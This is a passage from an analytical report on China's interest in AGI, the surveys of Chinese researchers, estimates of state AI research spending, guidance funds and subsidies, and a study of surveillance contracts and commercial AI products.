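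Allen's contacts raised the risk of war more than any other. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, said in a speech on 15 July 2018 that Chinese technologists and policymakers agreed about AI's "threat" to mankind and that countries should cooperate to prevent it. The private conversations Allen reports were about weapons, although Fu's statement sounds like concern about AGI. One official feared that states would attack each other more readily if machines did the fighting. A scholar at a military think tank supported something like arms control for AI but doubted that anyone could monitor it.

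Other speakers were keen on the same weapons. Zeng Yi, an executive at the state arms maker Norinco, predicted that future battlefields would have "no people fighting". (He is not the AI scientist Zeng Yi, who appears below.) Allen does not conclude that the diplomats were insincere, since governments have often lamented an arms race while taking part in it.

Allen admits that generalising about such a large leadership is "inherently presumptuous". He also spoke to people whose jobs included talking to foreigners, several of them at international conferences, where they would have been unlikely to disclose a secret AGI programme. But he was asking about the long-term importance of AI, so AGI would probably have come up if it had been a common theme among these people.

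Hannas and colleagues cite an early 2018 article in *China Military Science* in which two researchers at the army's Academy of Military Sciences called for more study of strong AI and superintelligence (AI that surpasses humans) for use in weapons.

### Scientists for and against

Most of the frequently quoted remarks by Chinese scientists come from a list that Hannas and colleagues published in 2022. Most of the remarks are undated in the study's text, so the table lists the most relevant ones in chronological order, using dates from the study's notes.

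| Date | Scientist | Remark |
|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | Zeng Yi, Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Narrow AI has risks of its own, and some general ability may make a system more robust |
| June 2019 | Xu Bo, director of the same institute | General AI has always been a dream, and "autonomous evolution" is a bridge to it |
| October 2019 | Huang Tiejun, Peking University | Superintelligence is the future, and human limitations should not restrict innovation |
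| October 2019 | Shi Luping, Tsinghua University | New brain-like electronic devices make this the best time to develop general AI |
| Undated | Gao Wen, Peking University | AI is at a critical stage on the way to strong AI |
| December 2021 | Dong Le, Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence | Research is following a path in the evolution of general AI |
| January 2022 | Zhu Songchun, director of the same institute | The goal is general agents that conform to human emotions, ethics and morals |

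All the dated remarks were made at least 18 months after the 2017 Plan, two of them after 2020. They show that several prominent scientists favoured general AI by 2019, but they are poor evidence of what scientists thought while officials were writing the Plan. The May 2017 panel is a better source for that.

The list is also slanted because Hannas and colleagues gathered it during a project to find Chinese institutions working on general AI. People who thought the work pointless or dangerous were unlikely to be included. Some of the speakers were also describing their own research. Xu's institute was studying the "bridge" to general AI he described, and Shi led a team that built brain-inspired chips.

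The best-known sceptic missing from it is Zhou Zhihua of Nanjing University, one of China's most cited machine-learning researchers. He told the *People's Daily* in November 2017 that strong AI was the kind found in science fiction films, while most scientists worked on the narrow kind. The interview is available in English as Nanjing University's *Professor Zhi-Hua Zhou, Active Both in Cutting-Edge Research and Science Popularization*. Zhou compared AI to the aeroplane, which borrowed an idea from birds and became useful without becoming a better bird. In 2018 he argued in a China Computer Federation magazine that serious researchers should not attempt strong AI even if it were possible. This was more restrictive than the position of Tan, who only wanted the goal kept at a distance.

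Zeng Yi spoke at a 2019 conference on beneficial AGI organised by the Future of Life Institute, an American group concerned with catastrophic risk. Hannas and colleagues call him a prominent advocate of AI safety and were evidently surprised that he supported general AI. He did so on safety grounds, arguing that a narrow system is likely to meet situations its designers did not foresee, and that a more general one might cope better.

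Some supporters of general AI were also concerned about its dangers. *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which Huang and Gao co-wrote, warned that humanity might face major security risks in an age of AGI. It traced the danger to models that people cannot interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and autonomous consciousness that people cannot control. Its proposed remedies included strict limits on an AGI's underlying values, and it also recommended training more researchers in strong AI. The paper is often cited as a sign of Chinese concern about AGI, but it is weak evidence about the late 2010s because it appeared in 2021.

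Philosophers also disagreed, so knowing that a thinker was Chinese does not help much in predicting their view of advanced AI. Song Bing, who runs the China centre of the Berggruen Institute, an American think tank, argued in interviews about a 2020 book that Chinese thinkers feared advanced AI less than Western ones because Chinese thought does not put humans at the centre of the world. She asked what was wrong with living alongside superintelligent machines. In *The Bostrom of China?*, Ding translated a long essay by another Chinese philosopher, Zhao Tingyang, who took the risks of superintelligence seriously enough to be compared with Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher best known for warning about them.

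### What the surveys found

Surveys avoid the problem of hand-picked quotations, but the ones that cover Chinese researchers have problems of their own.

CSET's *China AI Brain Research* includes a survey run between 5 January and 4 March 2020. CSET sent 42 questions to 390 specialists in brain-inspired AI and 452 generalists in AI or neuroscience. It asked whether brain-inspired AI research would lead to AGI, "meaning human-equivalent intelligence or better", which avoided the ambiguity of the Chinese term. Overall, 74% said yes, a figure that is often cited, including 83% of specialists and 64% of generalists. Of those who predicted AGI, 63% thought it was more than ten years away.

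Only 49 of the 842 people CSET contacted completed the survey, a response rate of 5.8%, so the 74% represents about 36 people. Even if the 49 were a random sample, the true figure could plausibly lie between about 60% and 84%. The gap between specialists and generalists is even less certain, because it would almost have disappeared if four fewer specialists had said yes.

A low response rate makes a result wrong only when the people who answer differ from those who don't, and here they probably did. The invitation came from an American university, and 86% of those who answered had studied or worked abroad. Researchers with strong views on AGI had more reason to finish a long questionnaire about it. Reminders also went out during the Spring Festival holiday, as COVID-19 was spreading. Half of the sample had chosen careers in brain-inspired AI and were being asked whether it would succeed.

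CSET also asked about the general level of concern over AI safety in China. Most respondents called it moderate, but a third of the specialists said there was none, compared with 12% of the generalists. Because the question was about other people's concern, the answers do not show how worried the respondents themselves were. Of the respondents, 96% agreed that next-generation AI needed international agreements to keep it safe.

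The 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues is the main source for the claim that Chinese researchers expected AGI early. Respondents educated in China expected human-level AI sooner than those educated in the United States. There was a similar gap between Asian respondents in general, who expected it in about 30 years, and North Americans, who expected it in 74. Hannas and colleagues treat this as a sign of Chinese optimism, though many of the Asian respondents no longer lived in Asia.

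Later rounds also make the Chinese figure look less exceptional. In 2016, the Chinese-educated group's median forecast was 28 years away, or 2044. By 2023, the median for all respondents had moved earlier, to 2047, close to that group's 2016 forecast. The overall medians do not show whether the difference between regions lasted.

A third survey seems to point the other way. *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023) reports 1,032 valid responses from China, collected between May and July 2021. The survey defined strong AI as AI at or above human level in all respects. Some 77% of respondents thought people should develop it, and 68% thought it would pose an existential risk to humanity, so many evidently held both views. Support for developing it was lowest among scholars in the humanities and social sciences, at 64%.

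Zeng and Sun concluded that Chinese respondents expected strong AI somewhat later than researchers abroad, but their evidence is weak. They report that 89% chose "after 2120" or an earlier date, and compare that with a foreign survey in which, by their account, 90% of AI scholars expected human-level AI by about 2109. But the 89% appears to include everyone who gave a date, however distant. The most common answer was 2050, only a few years later than the median for Chinese-educated researchers in 2016.

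The sample is much larger than CSET's but less expert. The researchers posted the questionnaire publicly and shared it through their own WeChat contacts, so the survey has no response rate. Fewer than a third of the respondents worked in AI. The most useful subgroup is the 63 people who held honours from Chinese AI and computing bodies, most of whom the organisers had invited through those bodies. About 81% of them thought strong AI was possible, 79% thought people should develop it and 72% saw an existential risk. When asked what autonomous AI could match by 2030, 21% said a fruit fly at most and 5% said a human.

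These figures are from 2021, but like CSET's, they show that most of the Chinese researchers who answered thought human-level AI was achievable. Neither survey supports a precise percentage or the claim that Chinese researchers expected it much sooner than everyone else.

### The 2019 principles

Two sets of ethical principles appeared within a few weeks of each other in 2019. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released the first, the Beijing AI Principles, in May with universities and companies as partners. Zeng Yi led the group that wrote them. The last principle, on long-term planning, encourages continuing research into the potential risks of AGI and superintelligence but does not call for stopping or delaying work on either.

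An expert committee on AI governance, set up under the science ministry, published the national principles on 17 June 2019. Their eight headings include fairness, privacy, shared responsibility, and safety and controllability. The principles do not mention AGI. The closest passage is under "agile governance", where the committee promises to keep studying the potential risks of more advanced AI in the future.

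CSET's profiles list both Zeng and Huang Tiejun as members of the national committee, so ignorance does not explain the difference. A national text had to satisfy more people than a Beijing one, and a vague phrase about more advanced AI may have been easier to agree on than a term many researchers associated with science fiction. The committee may also have thought nearer problems mattered more. Although neither document was legally binding, they show that by mid-2019 Chinese experts could raise long-term risk in both semi-official and official texts.

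### From public statements to policy

These statements show that the idea of AGI reached people close to power. Gao lectured to the Politburo and sat on the committee advising on the 2017 Plan, and Tan addressed the legislature. It is much harder to show that leaders adopted the idea after hearing it.

Tan's advice and Xi's instructions from the same season both called for stronger basic research, control over core technologies, more trained people and more work on law and ethics. This overlap is little evidence of influence, since both men were following the Plan. But Tan's lecture also covered general AI, which is missing from the account of Xi's speech. That difference suggests that general AI was more a topic of discussion among scientists than a subject of leaders' orders. Secret orders are possible, but a national effort across hundreds of universities and companies would have been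 difficult to organise without telling them.

Scientists' public claims are weak evidence of what they are working on, because claims and research can differ a good deal. CSET says its earlier studies used such claims to identify scientists who were pursuing general AI, and its 2023 study went on to examine their actual research. Jennifer Wang, a neuroscientist who assessed China's brain-inspired AI for the 2020 study, found a core of scientists with a real interest in it. But she wrote that the more provincial institutes "were happy to take the extra funding" in 2016 and carried on with the research they had already been doing.

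## How much the Chinese state spent on AI research

On 26 July 2018 Lieutenant General VeraLinn Jamieson, head of intelligence on the US Air Force staff, said that China had spent US$12 billion on AI in 2017 and would spend at least US$70 billion by 2020. The US$70 billion figure was still circulating in Washington at the end of 2019, when MIT Technology Review called its origin "something of a mystery". People often repeated it as the Chinese government's research budget. A budget that large could have funded a major AGI programme as well as the state's other AI goals.

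### What the general's figures counted

Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes Jamieson as estimating "total spending for artificial intelligence systems in China". She did not say that the money was for research or that it came from the government. Taken literally, her phrase includes what banks spent on fraud-detection software and what police forces spent on cameras. The Air Force did not publish its method. In the same speech she credited China with plans for a domestic industry "boasting [$]150 billion in cash". That figure looks like the 2017 Plan's target for the size of the core AI industry, which was not an amount to be held in cash.

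Both of her spending figures match published forecasts for the whole world. IDC (2017), a market research firm, put worldwide spending on "cognitive and artificial intelligence (AI) systems" at US$12.0 billion for 2017. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Where Merrill Lynch Sees AI and Robot Stocks Going From Here* (2017) reports a forecast of US$70 billion for the AI market, excluding robots, by 2020. The matches may be coincidences, and nobody has shown that the Air Force used either source. But if the whole world spent US$12 billion by IDC's measure, China can't have spent that much by itself. An earlier IDC forecast, reported by IoT Now, put the United States' share of that year's total at nearly US$9.7 billion.

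The figures were most misleading when compared with US spending. *China Leaving US Behind on Artificial Intelligence* (Pawlyk 2018) compared them with the Pentagon's US$7.4 billion for emerging technologies in fiscal 2017, about a third of which was for AI. A 2019 opinion article in The Hill compared the US$70 billion with the roughly US$4 billion that the Pentagon planned to spend on AI research. Both compared the spending of one American department with what may have been the spending of the entire Chinese economy.

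### CSET's estimate for 2018

In *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, a CSET paper, Acharya and Arnold (2019) tried to estimate how much the Chinese government spent on AI research and development (R&D). The finance ministry publishes no budget line for AI, so they took its figures for research of all kinds and multiplied them by an estimate of AI's share, based on two funding programmes whose projects outsiders can see.

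Central and local governments together reported spending 832.7 billion yuan on science and technology in 2018. Three lines in the accounts correspond to R&D as other countries define it: basic research (64.9 billion yuan), applied research (175.7 billion) and experimental development (196.0 billion). These total about US$63 billion at Acharya and Arnold's exchange rate of 6.9 yuan to the dollar.

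Acharya and Arnold used grants from the National Natural Science Foundation to estimate AI's share of basic research spending. They searched its 2018 grants for terms such as "machine learning" and "computer vision" and found 1,268 grants worth US$118 million, or 3.1% of the money. The foundation's own breakdown of its main programme showed 1.2% going to AI, or 3.2% with automation included. Acharya and Arnold put the share at 1% to 3%.

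For applied research and development, Acharya and Arnold used the National Key R&D Programmes, which fund work on practical problems and usually set numerical targets for it. They went through 40 calls for proposals containing 594 sub-projects. They counted 22 sub-projects as AI under a strict definition, which required a description to mention AI, intelligent systems or a specific AI method. The count rose to 85 when they also included "smart" technology, robots and autonomy. The calls gave no budgets for individual sub-projects, so they divided each programme's money equally among its sub-projects. AI's share of the money was 3% under the strict definition and 13% under the broader one. They lowered the 13% to 10% because much of the extra money was for robots and "smart" infrastructure, where a good deal of it probably went on hardware.

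Applied research and experimental development together cost 371.8 billion yuan. Of that, 3% is about 11 billion yuan (US$1.6 billion), and 10% is about 37 billion yuan (US$5.4 billion).

Estimating military research spending required more guesswork. The itemised lines in the accounts add up to only 523.9 billion of the 832.7 billion yuan, leaving 308.8 billion unexplained. Like earlier scholars, Acharya and Arnold presumed that some of this was military. To get an upper limit, they treated all of it as military, counted 60% as R&D, and assumed that AI received between 1% and 10%.

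| Type of research | Budget (billion yuan) | Assumed AI share | AI research (US$) | Stated certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian, basic | 64.9 | 1–3% | 90–290 million | Low to moderate |
| Civilian, applied and development | 371.8 | 3–10% | 1.6–5.4 billion | Low |
| Military | Up to 185 | 1–10% | 0.3–2.7 billion | Very low |
| Total | | | 2.0–8.4 billion | Very low |

Acharya and Arnold asked readers to treat these numbers only as rough orders of magnitude and not to cite the component figures on their own. They concluded, with "low to moderate confidence", that the government spent a few billion dollars on AI research in 2018. They had moderate to high confidence that it did not spend tens of billions a year.

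The caution about the first conclusion is justified. Applied research and development makes up about 95% of the civilian estimate, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the 3% to 10% share. That share comes from calls worth 13.6 billion yuan, which are used to represent a budget 27 times as large. The calls also date from October 2018 to August 2019, so most of them came after the year in question. The lower figure in the military row is not a real minimum, because it still assumes that all the unexplained money was military. Acharya and Arnold themselves thought this highly unlikely, and most of that money was local government spending.

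The second conclusion is much safer. Spending tens of billions on AI research would have taken a large part of the US$63 billion that China reported for all public R&D, from medicine to spaceflight. The finance ministry's total for 2017 was within about 13% of the national statistics bureau's, and outside bodies such as the OECD consider the bureau's figures credible. Chinese officials were also under pressure to raise research spending, so they had more reason to exaggerate it than to hide it. Much larger sums were announced for guidance funds, but those funds bought stakes in companies and mostly did not pay for research.

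A month before the estimate came out, a US government commission led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had declared that China was investing more in AI than the United States, according to the South China Morning Post's *China may be spending far less on AI research than previously thought*.

### A lower bound of US$138 million

Researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, suspected that Chinese figures were too poorly defined to compare with American ones. *A Tentative Framework for Examining U.S. and Chinese Expenditures* (Colvin, Babou and colleagues, 2019) set four conditions for a fair comparison. The money had to come from the central government, go to AI, pay for R&D, and have actually been spent.

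Their example of an unfair comparison was one that American commentators had made between US federal research spending and a fund of 100 billion yuan (about US$15 billion) that the city of Tianjin announced in 2018. If all of it had been spent on research in one year, the fund would have equalled about 6% of all R&D spending in China, public and private. It appeared to meet none of the conditions on source, research or actual spending, and much of it was meant for robotics and smart manufacturing.

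*A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D* (Colvin, Liu and colleagues, 2020) then applied the test to four civilian funding channels. It used the US government's definitions for counting its own spending, which classify a project as AI only if no other category, such as robotics or large-scale data analysis, fits it better.

The count for the science foundation includes five grant codes, covering the foundations of AI, machine learning, machine perception, language processing and knowledge representation. These received 210 million yuan (US$32 million) in 2018, about 1% of the grants examined. In the key programmes, a search for AI-related words across awards worth 22 billion yuan found 61 projects. Reading the descriptions reduced these to 11, worth 162 million yuan (US$24 million). Many of the others mentioned "artificial intelligence" but had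 little or nothing to do with it.

The third channel was the AI megaproject, the research programme most directly tied to the 2017 Plan. In October 2018 the science ministry offered 870 million yuan for 16 research tasks. Colvin and colleagues classed ten of the tasks as AI. The ministry had not published how it would divide the money, so they assumed equal shares, which gave 540 million yuan (US$82 million) for AI. The last channel, guidance funds, did not meet the test.

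The three sums add up to US$138 million. Colvin and colleagues call this a lower bound because it excludes regular funding for universities and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and AI work in neighbouring fields such as robotics. It is also not strictly an annual figure, because more than half of it comes from the megaproject. The megaproject's 870 million yuan was a budget rather than a record of spending, and they assumed it covered the whole life of the projects.

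### Why the two estimates are so far apart

CSET's civilian estimate, US$1.7 billion to US$5.7 billion, is between 12 and 41 times as large as US$138 million. Most of that gap closes when both teams' findings are limited to the same channels, as in this comparison by Colvin and colleagues:

| Channel, 2018 (US$ million) | Colvin and colleagues | Acharya and Arnold |
|---|---|---|
| Science foundation | 32 | 18–54 |
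| Key R&D programmes | 24 | 62–267 |
| AI megaproject | 82 | 131 |
| Total | 138 | 211–452 |

CSET's figures reach the billions only when Acharya and Arnold apply the shares they found to the whole national research budget. Colvin and colleagues refused to do this. The science foundation and the key programmes accounted for only about 10% of public civilian R&D and were among its most transparent parts. Both teams had also looked at parts of the budget they already knew funded AI research, so the share going to AI in the rest might well be smaller.

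Definitions explain most of the remaining difference. Colvin and colleagues put AI's share of the key programmes at 0.7%, while CSET put it at 3% to 13%. Using 0.7% instead of CSET's range in the calculation for applied research and development would lower the result from at least US$1.6 billion to less than US$400 million. Colvin and colleagues would object to that calculation as well, but it shows how much the estimate depends on whether a "smart" factory project counts as AI. Their own rule probably counts too little as AI, since it classes a self-driving car that relies on machine vision as robotics.

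The two teams also covered different levels of government and different dates. CSET's budget totals include local and possibly military spending, while Colvin and colleagues tried to count only central, civilian spending. For the key programmes, one team used awards from the 2018 funding round and the other used later calls for proposals.

"A few billion dollars" is therefore a fair guess if AI includes robots, smart infrastructure and some military work. Under a narrow definition, civilian spending may have been well below US$1 billion. Colvin and colleagues thought nobody could produce a credible national total. Their criticism doesn't support the US$70 billion figure, though, because they attributed a smaller share of spending to AI than CSET did.

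### US federal spending on AI research

The main American figure came from NITRD, a programme that coordinates federal computing research. MeriTalk reports that NITRD's *Supplement to the President's FY2020 Budget* (2019) included a request for US$973.5 million for civilian AI research, with the first breakdown by agency. Colvin and colleagues divided this into US$654.4 million for projects mainly about AI and US$319.1 million for AI work within other categories. Only the US$654.4 million is comparable with their figure of US$138 million for China.

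Acharya and Arnold used the same total, rounded to "nearly $1 billion". They also cited a Bloomberg Government analysis that found US$4 billion for AI and machine learning in the Pentagon's research plans for fiscal 2020. The two figures add up to about US$5 billion, and they concluded that China probably wasn't dramatically outspending the United States.

These figures allow only a rough comparison. The American figures are plans for 2020, while the Chinese figure is an estimate for 2018. The year matters a lot, since the same analysis put the Pentagon's AI research at only about US$1.4 billion in fiscal 2019. AIwire (2019) reported that no Defense Department figures were available alongside the civilian request. Grants of equal size also cover different expenses. China's science foundation does not let senior researchers draw salary from its grants, while its American counterpart allows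 up to two months' pay. NITRD also changed its reporting, and its *AI R&D Investments Dashboard* warns that its later AI figures are comparable only with others from the same programme.

MIT Technology Review also concluded from CSET's paper that most Chinese AI money seemed to go to civilian research and most American money to defence. The claim about American spending is reasonably secure, but the one about Chinese spending depends on the paper's estimate of military spending, which is its weakest part. The magazine later worded its claim about China more cautiously.

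### Military AI contracts

Two years later, CSET studied military spending again with better evidence. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) drew on 66,207 procurement notices that Chinese military units and state-owned defence companies published between 30 March and 1 December 2020. These included 18,354 public contracts for equipment ranging from toilet seats to combat drones. A keyword search found 523 contracts that might involve AI. Fedasiuk and colleagues discarded 180 of them, including some in which "learning" meant military education, and kept 343, or 1.9% of the equipment contracts.

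Most of these contracts were small. The 205 with a published price totaled US$49 million, and the largest was worth US$3 million. (A note in the study gives the total as 3.5 billion yuan, which must be a mistake for 350 million.) To estimate annual spending from these contracts, Fedasiuk and colleagues took 1.9% of the military's equipment budget, which they put at US$86 billion, and got about US$1.6 billion. They called this a floor because it left out secret projects and research. Their ceiling was the US$2.7 billion figure from CSET's 2019 paper.

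The lower estimate is less reliable than it sounds because it treats 1.9% of the number of contracts as 1.9% of the money. An equipment budget also pays for warships and fighter aircraft, so a few hundred small contracts could easily account for much less than 1.9% of it. Only 3,726 of the public contracts came from the armed services, and most of the rest came from defence companies and research institutes. The two ends of the range also cover different kinds of spending, with equipment purchases at the lower end and research at the upper end.

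CSET described Chinese military investment in AI as "roughly equivalent" to that of the United States, and the South China Morning Post went further with the headline *Chinese military may have an edge over US on artificial intelligence research*. CSET was comparing Chinese spending with the US$0.8 billion to US$1.3 billion that the American military spent on AI in 2020. But Fedasiuk and colleagues also cited US$1.7 billion to US$3.5 billion in American spending on unmanned and autonomous systems, which American analysts usually count separately. The Chinese sample included such systems, and 35% of its contracts were for intelligent or autonomous vehicles. Including them in the American total raises it to between US$2.5 billion and US$4.8 billion, mostly above the Chinese range.

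Estimates of American spending also differ. The Bloomberg analysis had found US$4 billion for AI at the Pentagon in fiscal 2020, at least three times the figure that Fedasiuk and colleagues used. If analysts differ that much over a budget the Pentagon publishes, an estimate of the Chinese military's spending could be wrong by more. CSET has since collected 2,857 Chinese military AI contracts from 2023 and 2024 for *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, mainly to find out which organisations won them.

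### How much of the money was for AGI

None of these studies estimated spending on AGI, and none of the budgets they used listed it separately. The best place to look for it is the 2018 call for proposals for the AI megaproject, because the 2017 Plan's only mention of general AI is in a field it assigned to that programme.

None of the 16 tasks has general AI in its title, though another topic from the same short list in the Plan, decisions under incomplete information, got its own task. The science ministry therefore left out general AI, at least by name, when it first turned the Plan's list into funded research. This is some of the better evidence against the view that the Plan's mention of general AI announced a major goal. However, it covers only one year's call, and researchers can work towards general AI under another heading.

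Three of the megaproject's tasks could plausibly count as steps toward AGI: new kinds of neural network, causal reasoning across different media, and an engine for learning "generalizable" knowledge of particular domains. If the money was divided equally among all the tasks, these three received about 163 million yuan (US$25 million) in total. Depending on how strictly AGI research is defined, the megaproject's spending on it could range from zero to most of the 870 million yuan.

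The science foundation's grants raise a similar difficulty. The foundation had a grant code for AI inspired by cognition and neuroscience, where brain-inspired work on general intelligence was most likely to appear. Colvin and colleagues left this code out of their total because, under the American definitions, most of it belonged to computing hardware or human-machine interaction. An analyst looking for AGI money would therefore have to put back some of what they removed. The amounts were small, at least in the foundation's main programme, which gave AI about 139 million yuan in 2018. The five codes that Colvin and colleagues counted received 102 million of that, leaving roughly 37 million yuan (under US$6 million) for brain-inspired AI and intelligent systems together.

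The code for natural language processing may matter just as much in hindsight, because large language models came out of that field, although few people in 2018 would have called its funding AGI spending. The code received 26 million yuan (about US$4 million) across the seven programmes that Colvin and colleagues examined.

The larger sums in CSET's estimate probably did not fund AGI research. Colvin and colleagues found no key programme dedicated to AI, and projects in the key programmes had to meet targets such as the cost or size of a component. CSET estimated that basic research on all kinds of AI received between US$90 million and US$290 million, and theoretical work on AGI could have been only a part of that. CSET also found that China favoured applied AI research, but this partly follows from its method, because only 15% of all the R&D money in its calculation was for basic research.

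Some of the spending cannot be traced. The Academy of Sciences and the universities paid for research out of their regular funding, cities backed their own laboratories, and nobody outside the government knows what the unexplained 308.8 billion yuan was spent on. The published budgets show no sign of a dedicated AGI programme, but one could have been hidden in this spending.

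## How state money reached AI companies

Research budgets mostly funded laboratories, many of them in universities and state institutes. Companies got most of their public support in other ways. The 2017 Plan called for support "guided by the financial administration and dominated by the market", in DigiChina's translation. The state would pay for basic research, shared technology and demonstration projects, and use venture funds and similar channels to steer private capital into AI. Companies would choose their own technical routes and stay "oriented toward application".

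Chinese researchers disagreed about how far the state should lead. Mei Nelson covers this debate in *AI Policy and China*, DigiChina's October 2019 collection of work by 14 specialists on "state-led development". *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, 2025) describes the relationship between the state and private firms as collaborative rather than top-down. But the Chinese market included a lot of state money. TechNode (2020) reported that state-backed firms managed 60.5% of the country's venture capital and private equity at the end of 2019.

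### A guidance fund from announcement to investment

Guidance funds had the largest headline figures. *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds*, a CSET study by Luong, Arnold and Murphy (2021), draws on hundreds of Chinese documents to explain how they operate. A government agency creates a fund, sets a fundraising target and contributes part of the money, typically 20% to 30%. Outside investors are supposed to supply the rest, which officials call "social capital". To attract them, the agency may give up some of its returns or agree to cover their losses. A manager then buys stakes in companies or puts the money into smaller "sub-funds" that choose the companies. The stakes are usually too small to give control, according to Caixin Global (2020).

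Xinhua's *Shanghai to set up multi-billion-dollar fund to develop AI* (2018) reported in September 2018 that the city would launch an AI fund of about 100 billion yuan (US$14.6 billion). The fund opened on 31 August 2019 with an initial 10 billion yuan, and the other 90 billion was still a plan. He (2019), in *Shanghai launches AI investment fund*, names two state-owned groups, Guosheng and Lingang, as its leaders, alongside private equity firms such as Yunfeng Capital. The fund invests directly and through sub-funds. CompassList's *Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund* describes the fund's targets as early-stage technology companies and leading firms that apply AI.

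In December 2021 the AI fund agreed to invest in SenseTime, a face-recognition company that was selling shares to the public in Hong Kong. Yicai Global lists the fund among nine "cornerstone" investors, who commit to buying shares before the public sale. SenseTime was already Asia's largest AI company by revenue, so this was not an early-stage investment, although the company planned to spend 60% of the proceeds on research and development. The US government then blacklisted SenseTime, which withdrew the offer and relaunched it. Several cornerstone investors dropped out, and AVCJ reports that two bodies controlled by the Shanghai government helped fill the gap. The AI fund may not have bought the shares it pledged to buy, but the city was clearly willing to support the company.

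### Money announced, raised and spent

By early 2020 China had 1,741 guidance funds, with combined targets of 11 trillion yuan (US$1.55 trillion). Luong and colleagues report that they had raised 4.76 trillion yuan (US$672 billion), or 43% of that. Individual funds show similar gaps:

| Fund | Announced (yuan) | Known to have followed (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| All guidance funds, all industries | 11 trillion | 4.76 trillion raised by early 2020 |
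| China Internet Investment Fund, 2017 | 100 billion | 30 billion raised at launch |
| Shanghai AI fund, 2018 | About 100 billion | 10 billion initial size in 2019 |
| Tianjin smart manufacturing fund, 2018 | 10 billion over five years | 3.64 billion paid out by 2019 |

Some state venture funds also raised money without investing it. In 2018 state auditors found that one in six of the provincial funds they sampled had never made an outside investment. A Chinese market research firm cited by Luong and colleagues said many regions had set up AI funds despite having few AI companies, and that some managers stretched the rules to find investments. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, points out that Sichuan province's target for its core AI industry was twice Beijing's, although Beijing had more than 20 times as many AI firms.

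Much of the "social capital" also came from the state. Government bodies and provincial state-owned companies supplied about 81% of the money in four Shandong funds. The national internet fund raised its first 30 billion yuan from large banks and telecoms firms, and the three investors that Fortune (2017) names are all state-controlled.

The national totals are also misleading because they cover every industry, from biotechnology to car parts, and build up over many years. They can also count the same money twice, once in a parent fund and again in its sub-funds. *Shanghai boosts key industries with new fund investments* (Shanghai Municipal Government, January 2026) announced 4.71 billion yuan for 17 sub-funds with a combined size of 22.89 billion yuan, and a writer could quote either figure as the city's investment.

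ITIF (2019), a Washington technology policy think tank, wrote that the funds had raised US$530 billion and were "a massive vehicle" for subsidising Chinese technology companies. But a fund that buys shares may later sell them at a profit, so the full amount it invests is not a subsidy. Luong and colleagues found that the better-run funds were raising and investing large amounts, and judged the model very likely better than handing cash to favoured companies.

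### Local subsidies, industrial parks and tax relief

Cities also gave money directly, usually in much smaller amounts. A high-tech zone in Wuhan set aside 200 million yuan a year (about US$30 million) for recruiting talent and innovation, according to New America. Shanghai offered major AI projects up to 100 million yuan each, along with access to data on health care, education and tourism.

The typical payment could be small, as it was in Tianjin. The city's 100 billion yuan AI fund got most of the foreign attention, but *Tianjin invests in intelligent technology to boost economy* (China Daily, 2020) gives results for a smaller smart manufacturing fund announced at the same time. The city said it had paid 3.64 billion yuan from this smaller fund towards 911 projects by 2019, an average of about 4 million yuan (US$600,000) each. That amount might help a factory install robots, but it would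 not support a large research laboratory for long.

Industrial parks offered companies premises near others in the same business. In late 2017 the authority running Shanghai's Lingang area signed agreements with Baidu, iFlytek and two chip designers, Horizon Robotics and Cambricon. Beijing announced an AI park in its Mentougou district a few weeks later, but New America saw no major resources behind it and expected companies to prefer places where the industry was already established.

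Tax relief is the hardest channel to measure. The 2017 Plan called for tax incentives for small AI companies and start-ups, and for the use of existing schemes such as deductions for research costs, but it gave no rates or totals. Such relief goes to any company that qualifies, so officials do not have to pick a technology. But a deduction from taxable profit is worth little, at least at first, to a start-up with no profit.

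### The national team

The companies that the science ministry named to its "National Team" received privileged access more than money. In DigiChina's *Drafting China's National AI Team for Governance* (2019), which belongs to the same collection as Nelson's article, Benjamin Larsen explains that each company had to run an "open innovation platform" in its field. It would share data, software tools and computing resources with smaller firms, and report to the government every year. In return, officials opened parts of the public sector to it:

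| Company | Field | What officials opened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu | Self-driving cars | Space for testing vehicles |
| Alibaba | Smart cities | City infrastructure |
| Tencent | Medical imaging | Public medical data |
| iFlytek | Voice and language | The court system |
| SenseTime (added in 2018) | Computer vision | Surveillance systems |

By August 2019 there were 15 platforms. Applicants proposed their own fields, and experts chosen by the ministry judged the applicants' technical ability and likely results. A company could have proposed general AI, but the first five fields were all practical. Larsen thought the platforms would probably have appeared without central planning, since leading AI companies in other countries were building similar ones.

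### Police contracts and software

Government purchasing gave companies income and sometimes data. An August 2018 contract for a city police force in Heilongjiang province required a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images.

In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2022), Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman tested whether access to such data also helped companies develop commercial products. They identified 7,837 Chinese face-recognition companies and matched them with 28,023 public security contracts from 2013 to 2019. They counted the software each company registered with the industry ministry and used a neural network to sort it by intended customer.

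They couldn't see how much data each police force shared, so they used the number of modern surveillance cameras per resident in the area that issued the contract. They called contracts from places above the median "data-rich" and the others "data-scarce". Their model is:

yᵢₜ = Σₖ β₁ₖTₖᵢₜDataᵢ + Σₖ β₂ₖTₖᵢₜ + αₜ + γᵢ + εᵢₜ

Here yᵢₜ is the number of commercial products company i had released by half-year t. Tₖᵢₜ equals 1 when the company is k half-years from its first contract, and Dataᵢ equals 1 if that contract was data-rich. The term αₜ removes changes that affected every company, such as a boom in AI, γᵢ removes permanent differences between companies, and εᵢₜ is random error. The β₂ terms trace output before and after a data-scarce contract, and the β₁ terms show how much higher output was with a data-rich contract. Economists call this a triple-differences design because it compares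 companies before and after a contract, companies with and without contracts, and contracts with more and less data.

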